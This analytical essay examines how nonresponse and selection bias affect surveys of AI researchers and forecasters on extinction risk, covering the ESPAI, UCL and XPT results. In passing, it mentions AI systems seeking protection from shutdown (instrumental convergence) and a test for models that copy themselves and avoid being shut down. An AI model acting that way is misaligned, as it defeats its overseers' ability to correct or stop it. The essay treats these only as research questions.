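The number of respondents enters Meng's formula only through f. If an organiser invites ten times as many people from a population ten times as large, and the response rate and correlation stay the same, the survey gets ten times as many answers but has the same error. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual margin of error for a mean is about 0.7 points either way for 2,778 answers and 0.2 for 27,780. The larger survey therefore reports a narrower margin around an estimate that is still wrong by 2.4 points. A random sample of about 70 people, all of whom responded,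 would typically come as close to the truth.

Covering more of the same population reduces the error, but slowly. With the correlation still at 0.05, the error is 1 point when half the population responds, 0.5 when 80% do, and 0.1 when 99% do. As *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains, people rightly expect a 99% sample to be almost free of error, but wrongly expect the same of samples that are merely big.

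Surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States show this mistake clearly because their estimates can be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined three of them. The largest, which collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in mid-May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

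Ipsos recruited the small poll's panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access at home. The poll's size does not explain why it did better, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India, one with a median of 25,000 responses and one with 2,700. The larger was again further from the official count.

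The Facebook survey is also evidence of how large r can get. More than half of American adults had received a dose by mid-May, so an overestimate of 17 points means vaccinated people were at least twice as likely as others to be counted. That is the ratio Christiano said would surprise him, and it remained after the organisers weighted the answers by age and gender. Some of the overestimate may come from false answers or errors in the official records. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework does not account for other kinds of error. The vaccine surveys and the Trump polls are also well known because they went wrong, so they are probably worse than typical. They do show that a ratio of 2 is possible in a large, competently run survey, though a ratio of 3 would be worse than either case.

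Christiano also argued that nonresponse biases comparisons between years less than it biases the figures themselves. That is true if the lean stays constant, but in the vaccine surveys it did not. The errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, so the two large surveys overestimated the speed of vaccination as well as its level. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the errors could have grown even if people's response habits stayed the same. Early on, vaccination depended mostly on eligibility, and later it depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to willingness to answer surveys. Something similar could happen with AI if opinions about its risks became more closely related to that willingness. The reply disputes the broader criticism, arguing that no single number is enough to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

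### Assuming nothing about the people who did not respond

All of these calculations require a guess about r or the correlation. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show what remains without one. The lowest possible share is the one in which no nonrespondent holds the opinion, and the highest is the one in which all of them do:

lowest = observed share × response rate

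highest = lowest + share of people who did not respond

If 40% of respondents are concerned and the response rate is 15%, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The interval is 85 points wide because 85% of people did not respond, so a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow it. At that response rate, a mean forecast of 16.2%, as on the ESPAI's main extinction question, is consistent with a population mean anywhere from 2.4% to 87.4%. The population median could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, since the nonrespondents are the majority and could all give the same answer.

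The problem is worse for political polls. Dominitz and Manski analyse a July 2024 New York Times/Siena poll with a response rate of about 1.4%. The usual method gives Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. Assuming nothing about nonrespondents, they get 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Even at the 60% response rate that lilly mentioned as a journal standard, if 40% of respondents gave an answer, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. Weighting cannot narrow such bounds unless the organiser assumes something about nonrespondents' opinions.

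The worst case is a poor forecast of the true figure because it implausibly assumes that all the missing researchers agree with one another. But it does show how much of a survey's apparent precision comes from assumptions, and even modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. With a 15% response rate, if the share of concerned people among nonrespondents is within 10 points of the 40% among respondents, the population share is between 31.5% and 48.5%. At the same response rate, the ratio of 3 in the EA Forum argument means that only 14% of nonrespondents are concerned, while Christiano's 1.5 means that 29% are.

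## Checking surveys of machine learning researchers

The 2023 ESPAI is the latest round that outsiders can check. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still lists the results as coming soon. A newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Three years of rapid progress may have changed many researchers' minds, but the two questions differ, and the kinds of people who answered them may differ too.

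### From 21,800 names to 2,650 finished questionnaires

Grace and colleagues report how many of the authors who had published at the ESPAI's six venues in 2022 remained at each step.

| Step | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | – |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | – |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
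| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

The organisers could not reach about 15% of the researchers, either because they found no email address or because the message bounced. Some had probably changed jobs recently, perhaps from a university to a company, which would make industry's share of the sample slightly too small.

By far the largest loss was the 15,189 people, 82% of those with working addresses, who never opened the survey.

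Of the 3,270 who did open it, 492 left without answering anything. They could first see up to three pages of questions, the third of which mentioned human extinction, so some may have left because of the subject. Suppose all 492 left for that reason and would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Among the people who stayed, 42% answered below 5%. Adding the 492 would raise that share to 51% and bring the median just under 5%. AI Impacts is probably right that the real effect was small, since people also close surveys because they are busy or bored, but the headline figure has only a small margin for this kind of bias.

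Attrition after that point cannot explain the 2023 result. AI Impacts considered a worst case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The 2022 result is less certain because only 73% of the 738 respondents finished the survey. If those who left had been the least concerned, the true median would have been at about the 32nd percentile of the finishers' answers. But the medians were the same in 2023, when hardly anyone left, which suggests that the people who left in 2022 were not unusually unconcerned about AI.

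### Why the other 82% stayed away

Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think their opinions about risk did not keep them from opening it.

The invitation was worded neutrally, so a researcher who had never heard of the organisers could hardly have refused because of the extinction questions. But the emails also named AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn, and they linked to earlier rounds of the survey, the first of which was among the most discussed papers of 2017. The invitation also gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Someone who regards all forecasts of AI progress as hype has less reason to open the survey than someone who expects machines to do every job by 2050, and those two people probably disagree about risk as well.

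In 2022, Grace ran a rough test for AI Impacts of whether recognition mattered, by sending out invitations with different logos and affiliations. The logos all drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders, and the affiliations made no consistent difference. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the emails varied too. The worry is also that recognition affects which researchers answer, and response rates can't rule that out. If a logo attracted fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptics, the response rate would stay the same.

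The regional results are better evidence. Researchers who had studied in North America were presumably the most likely to recognise a group based in Berkeley. Yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, compared with 10% for those who had studied in Asia.

AI Impacts also takes the low dropout as evidence that few researchers stayed away because they disliked questions about extinction. If many had, others with the same dislike should have left on reaching those questions, and very few did. The inference has some force, but a person ten minutes into a fifteen-minute questionnaire, with $50 promised, has a good reason to finish whatever they think of the subject, while a person deciding whether to open an email has not yet put in any time.

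In the survey, 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, and AI Impacts takes this as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. Removing all of them would leave the median answer on extremely bad outcomes at 5%. Even if every one of them had answered above the median, the new median would be the answer at the 45th percentile of the full sample, which is also 5%.

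Milder interest is harder to dismiss. According to Grace and colleagues, about 1,100 respondents, or roughly two fifths, had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", and their median for extinction was 9%. If such people were keener to respond than their colleagues, the sample overstates concern somewhat. (The preprint also says that 71% of this group, and 34% of those who had thought about it little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These figures do not fit the 38% for all respondents, because they would leave almost nobody in the middle group above 10%. They are best ignored.)

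AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning a few conversations at most. Their median probability of extinction was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so motivated participation by worried researchers cannot explain the 5%.

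The comparison covers only people who responded, so it doesn't show whether unworried researchers were less likely to respond. A researcher who rarely thinks about AI's future and sees nothing to fear in it may be especially likely to delete the email. Equal medians also don't show that two groups hold the same views, because so many people answer exactly 5%. A group in which 30% answered below 5% could have the same median as a group in which 49% did.

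There is almost no direct evidence from people who refused to take the surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why, and 12 of the tens of thousands who could have used it did. Two of the 12 wanted to prevent effects they expected the research to have, such as building support for slowing AI down or drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

AI Impacts says that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents have reasons of this kind, though it doubts the figure is that high. Suppose the figure is 10%, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. The share of the whole population giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would then be 53% instead of 58%, and the median would stay at 5%. If the proportion were two in twelve, as it was among those who used the link, the share would be just under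 50% and the median would fall below 5%. Twelve answers are far too few to show which proportion is more accurate.

### Groups that responded less often

For the 2023 round, the organisers also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. This let them compare response rates between groups and see how the respondents in each group had answered.

| Group | Response relative to average | How its respondents differed | Likely effect on the results |
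|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | same extinction median as academics (5%) | little |
| Women | 66% | expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad | both extremes slightly too high |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | almost the same level of concern | little |
| Studied in Asia | 84% | higher extinction median, earlier arrival of human-level AI | risk too low, arrival too late |

The gender gap in response rates is large, but it cannot change the results much because women were only about a tenth of the population. If they responded at two thirds of the average rate, they would make up about 7% of the sample. If their average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome were five percentage points below men's, weighting them by their share of the population would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points.

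The regional gap has the opposite effect. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Including more of them would probably have made the results more alarming about extinction but slightly more hopeful overall. Asked about the overall impact of such machines, they gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% among respondents who had studied in North America. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5%.

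Highly cited researchers are too busy to answer surveys, as critics sometimes suspect of senior researchers in general. Critics also suspect that senior researchers are less worried, but that depends on how one measures seniority. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 51% among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48% among those with at least twenty, whose median was therefore slightly below 5%. A survey weighted towards long experience would report a lower figure, but not drastically lower.

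All these comparisons are reliable only if, within a group such as women or industry researchers, those who ignored the email think like those who answered it. Public records can show where a person works, but not whether they deleted the invitation because they disliked the subject.

### The critics' case

Many critics start with who runs the survey. AI Impacts, which runs it, has long been close to people who worry about extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, funded the 2023 round. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how the organisers framed the questions and to the links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has devoted a lot of money and effort to AI risk.

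AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any particular funder because funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. This is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but a weaker answer to the milder charge that people preoccupied with extinction will write a questionnaire that asks about it several times.

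Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint is mainly about the questions, and bad questions would distort the results even if everybody answered. But regret can also cause a selection effect in later rounds, because a sceptic who feels misused will presumably decline the next invitation. If this had happened often, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two venues AI Impacts had already surveyed, should have looked more worried than those from the four new venues, but they did not.

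A survey by a different team is a more useful check than an argument about motives. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part. Their survey asked about long-run outcomes using the same five categories as the ESPAI, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The ESPAI's median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Differences in who answered, or in the questions that came before, seem at least as likely to explain the gap as a temporary dip in concern. The check is not fully independent, because Zhang had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI.

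Given this and the ESPAI's own 10% under a different wording, a range of about 2% to 10% is a safer description of the field's median than 5% alone. Participation would have to be very uneven to push the median far outside that range.

### The University College London survey

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict the ESPAI. In the summer of 2024, the team surveyed researchers in more than 90 countries and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the question as "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories by hand.

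The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, apparently because they counted different people. The 99,516 invitations produced 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. A 7.6% rate would mean about 7,560 people, so the team presumably counted everyone who began the survey, including those whose answers were not analyzed. AI Impacts says the team excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires. That would mean people completed roughly 5,300 questionnaires and abandoned about 2,200 more.

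| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 to working addresses | 99,516 |
| Opened or began the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | about 7,560 (7.6%) |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The ESPAI's response rate was higher by a factor of 2.3 on the broad count and 3.5 on the narrow one, though the real difference is smaller if many of the 99,516 addresses were dead. AI Impacts also makes two criticisms that matter more than the response rate. It says the UCL team reports no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias and does not make clear how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but it did publish evidence about nonresponse bias in its own survey.

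Even so, uneven participation probably did not hide a large group whose main worry is extinction. If such people had been only a third as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 8.5%, compared with 3% among respondents.

The 3% figure is also consistent with a median extinction probability of 5%, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they consider possible. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but thought mass disinformation almost certain, the median would be 5%, and perhaps nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

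The ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern within a single sample. When asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. The two surveys also agree fairly well on general outlook. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw the reverse, while 68% of the ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

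The UCL result is good evidence that few researchers put extinction at the top of their list, but weak evidence about how likely they think extinction is, since nobody asked them for a probability. A policymaker can use the UCL survey to learn what the field would like regulators to work on first, but would need the ESPAI for the field's estimate of the risk.

### Interest in the subject

An older survey shows what can happen when interest in the subject affects who answers. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent four groups the same questions, including how likely human-level machine intelligence was to lead to an existential catastrophe.

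| Group | Invited | Responded | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |

More worried groups had higher response rates. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence were over six times as likely to answer as members of the Greek association. The mean for all respondents was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if the four groups had responded at equal rates and each group's answers had stayed the same.

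The ESPAI avoids this problem by contacting a single list of authors rather than groups chosen for their interests. But some of the 18,459 authors on that list will resemble the conference participants, and many more will resemble the Greek association's members, so the pattern could recur among them in a weaker form.

Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what people who hadn't answered their survey thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused to answer what he considered a biased questionnaire. They then pressed 28 randomly chosen nonrespondents to reply, and three did. The two from the group of most-cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than that group's average, whereas one would expect later dates if sceptics were the ones staying away. Three replies are too few to say much about nonrespondents' views, and mostly show how hard it is to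 survey people who don't want to take part.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and protection from being switched off. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so concern in that sample extended well beyond people familiar with the safety arguments, as it did in the ESPAI.

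The ESPAI also links familiarity with higher estimates, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this too could be a selection effect. An organiser could measure how much the arguments themselves change estimates by giving a random half of the respondents a summary of the arguments for and against before asking for a probability.

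## Checking the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT required far more work from its participants than any of these surveys did. A small number of people spent four months forecasting, arguing and revising. That should produce more careful answers than a 15-minute questionnaire, but it also makes selection effects more likely, because few people with no interest in existential risk would take on so much work.

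All accounts agree that 169 people took part, but they disagree about how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, the same figures given earlier, but the two numbers are swapped. The original report, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. That leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which is more than the 80 in Hadshar's count.

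### How the tournament worked

The organisers looked for experts by writing to university departments, research labs and existential-risk organisations, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest, according to a passage of the journal article quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the article with the original report. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers then offered places to the best qualified.

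Credentials decided who got a place only among people who had already volunteered. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many AI researchers saw the advertisement and ignored it. The original report says that the people who signed up can't be called representative of the experts in their fields, and it includes an appendix on how hard it was to recruit experts.

In the first of the four stages, participants made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams, mostly in writing, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons and revise their own. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made. The tournament had 59 questions, some with several dates, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15.

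The tournament offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would forecast. A forecaster could earn that reward by learning what the other side believed without agreeing with any of it.

### The forecasts

Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The table gives the median forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and of the AI experts, 30 of whom answered the question on catastrophe and 29 the question on extinction. The XPT counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

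| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The ratio between the groups' medians is largest for extinction by 2030, where the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters'. But the difference is only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for 2100. The ratio also depends on whether superforecasters who wrote 0.0001%, or one in a million, meant that and not one in a hundred thousand, and few people have any practice at telling those probabilities apart.

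The superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still thought it important. When the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

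Opinions within each group differed far more than the two medians did. Among superforecasters who gave extinction by 2100 a nonzero chance, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* points out that one superforecaster gave extinction by 2030 a 10% chance, which is 100,000 times the group's median. Some answers were careless. One participant recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few such mistakes hardly affect a median of 88 answers.

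The AI experts' median is less secure because it rests on 29 people. Two of them gave very low answers for extinction by 2100. The rest ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty, with roughly a third each between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, and above 10%. Approximating this with nine people in each band, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives a median of about 2.5%, close to the real 3%. If the 29 were a random sample of AI experts, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run roughly from the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest, or from 0.5% to 11%. The superforecasters' 0.38% lies just below that range, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But even without any selection effect, the gap could easily be half or double its published size.

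### What four months of discussion changed

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that it had expected argument to bring forecasters' views closer together. Karger's report instead describes minimal convergence after participants exchanged millions of words. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The final medians therefore mostly reflect the opinions participants started with.

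Participants have offered more mundane reasons for the lack of movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion became much less useful after a couple of weeks and was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters he met regarded recent AI progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion at all. Yet another often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then.

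The organisers later doubted the format too. Participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and the journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, says this may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. Because the debate was so patchy, the lack of convergence is weak evidence that the two groups could not have persuaded each other. Many participants may never have properly considered the other side's case.

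### Effective altruism and the expert sample

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had also worked for more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup is a weak tie to the movement, and someone might go out of curiosity, but surely fewer than 42% of a random sample of AI researchers would have attended one.

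If AI experts attended meetups at the same rate as the other experts, about 12 of the 29 had been to one. If nine of those 12 answered above the median and three below it, excluding all 12 would lower the median from about 2.5% to about 1%, based on the approximate spread of the experts' answers. If all 12 answered above it, the median would fall to about 0.5%, almost as low as the superforecasters' figure. The second case is unlikely, but the first is plausible and would remove more than half of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

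Removing these people would correct the sample only for some target populations. If the target is AI researchers in general, the XPT had far too many people with ties to effective altruism. If the target is people who have studied how AI might cause a catastrophe, many of the best-informed candidates have such ties, and leaving them out would create a new selection effect. "AI experts" could mean either group. Since more than half of the XPT's experts had spent less than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, the sample was probably a mixture of the two.

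The nuclear forecasts suggest that part of the gap is not about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calculated that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, or 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is almost the same. The institute describes AI as the area of greatest disagreement, which is true in percentage points because both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

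Special knowledge of AI can't explain why nuclear experts were also about seven times as worried as superforecasters. Specialists in any danger may know more about it than generalists, or may overrate it. A tournament about existential risk may also attract the most worried people from every field. The institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. This pattern fits a general disposition to expect disaster better than expertise in one subject. But there were only about a dozen nuclear experts, so the close match between the two ratios could be a coincidence.

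Forecasts from other groups help bound the size of the selection effect. The AI safety researchers who answered Bensinger's survey gave a median of 30%, though for a much broader event than extinction. If people like them had filled the XPT's expert sample, its median for extinction would probably have been well above 3%. But LEAP's experts gave medians for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 2100 that were less than half those of the XPT's experts, even though four years of rapid AI progress might have been expected to raise the estimates. The XPT may have attracted unusually worried experts, but LEAP's different methods could also explain its lower figures.

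### Who dropped out

Dropout was heavy and very uneven. According to a footnote in the journal article, quoted in *Deep Analysis*, 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts.

| | Started | Finished | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| All | 169 | 111 | 34% |

Commenters on the institute's announcement gave these rates, and the original report also puts overall attrition at roughly 34%. The rates are correct only if the tournament started with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. If those two numbers were swapped, the dropout rates would be 10% for superforecasters and 56% for experts.

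Losing half of the experts affected the medians less than one might expect because the organisers kept the forecasts of people who left. The results therefore include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, even though only 39 experts of any kind finished. The dropouts probably did more damage to the debate, because fewer experts were left to make their case. Superforecasters slightly outnumbered experts at the start and outnumbered them by almost two to one at the end. Several participants thought this had contributed to the lack of convergence, though one of them thought other causes were more important, including the strong identities that the teams developed.

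Hadshar gives the tournament forecasts of people who answered a later survey, which allows a rough comparison between those who stayed involved and those who did not. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the 21 AI experts who answered, it was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. In both groups, those who did not answer had tended to give higher forecasts.

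If worried people were the most motivated to stay, one would expect the opposite. The comparison only approximates one between finishers and dropouts, because more superforecasters answered the survey than completed the tournament. And with only eight AI experts missing, two or three different answers could have changed the result. But there is no sign that dropout inflated the experts' estimate, and the gap between the groups was slightly wider among those who answered, at about nine to one.

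In the same survey, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The AI experts' median was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The groups look much closer on the longer horizon, which suggests that they disagreed partly about timing. However, the question did not require AI to be the cause, and in the tournament itself the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was already 1%. Their apparent increase from 0.225% to 1% may therefore come largely from the change of question rather than the assumption about AI.

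### Openness to unorthodox views

A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed a subtler selection effect. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, so joining another one is normal for them. It is much stranger for a professor or an engineer to give up months of spare time to debate existential risk with strangers. The experts who did so may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and such people may also be more willing to accept that AI could kill everyone. The commenter took the experts' 51% dropout rate as a sign that many had second thoughts.

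The dropout rate is poor evidence for this, because there are simpler reasons to leave. Participants complained about the effort, and one spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast. People with demanding research jobs would have found the time hardest to spare. Also, if the argument were right, the experts who stayed would have been the most open, and should therefore have been the most worried. But those who answered the final survey were slightly less worried than the full group.

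The openness explanation fits the nuclear forecasts better, since an open-minded nuclear expert should be as ready as an open-minded AI expert to take extinction seriously. But a general readiness to believe dramatic claims about AI should also affect short-term forecasts. The original report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If openness matters, it seems to affect how people judge long chains of reasoning about the distant future, but not what they expect from AI in the next few years.

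Superforecasters are also a selected group, and the selection could lower their estimates. They earned the title on questions that usually resolved within two years. Dramatic change is rare over such short periods, so people who habitually bet on little change do well. The same habit could seriously hurt their forecasts of a technology over eight decades. Hadshar adds that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so 88 of them may provide far fewer than 88 independent opinions.

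Neither group is a neutral baseline. The gap could exist because the experts are unusually worried, because the superforecasters are unusually reluctant to predict change, or both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-term results give no obvious reason to attribute the gap to one group alone.

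The commenter suggested a good test: give all participants personality questionnaires and recruit a third group for the same months of work. University staff and doctoral students in unrelated subjects would be suitable because their time is about as scarce as the experts'. If those who accepted also gave high estimates, despite having no background in AI or existential risk, willingness to take part would be a likely explanation. The XPT's survey of the public can't replace this group because filling in a questionnaire isn't an unusual thing to do.

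### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The follow-up, run with 22 people in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its results also bear on the suspicion that XPT participants had not engaged with each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in July 2023 that many of them may have been new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and probably had too little time to absorb it among a dozen other questions.

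The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, had 11 members each. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

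| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

These medians can't be used to estimate typical opinion, because the organisers chose people for the same opinions that the medians summarise. In an ordinary survey, opinions may have some influence on who takes part, but here they determined it. The median of all 22 participants would fall between the figures of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group only because the organisers wanted two groups of equal size. With 14 sceptics and eight concerned participants, it would have fallen among the sceptics' figures, and with the numbers reversed it would have been far higher, without anyone's opinion changing.

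The two groups were also further apart than the experts and superforecasters in the XPT. The sceptics' 0.12% is about a third of the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction, even though the new question also counted an unrecoverable collapse. The concerned group's 20% is almost seven times the figure from the XPT's AI experts. Quoting 20% and 0.12% as the views of experts and superforecasters makes the ratio between their forecasts look about 20 times as large as it was in the XPT.

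The design can test explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, since both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well. The concerned group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of outside events. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

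The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if testers found no such system, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. Even so, answering this question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the two groups.

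An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how little even a good crux moves people. Imagine a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some question will resolve "yes". If it does, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. These have to average out to the starting point:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

A question like this was among the more informative in the study, but the worse of the two answers still leaves the sceptic's estimate far below 20%.

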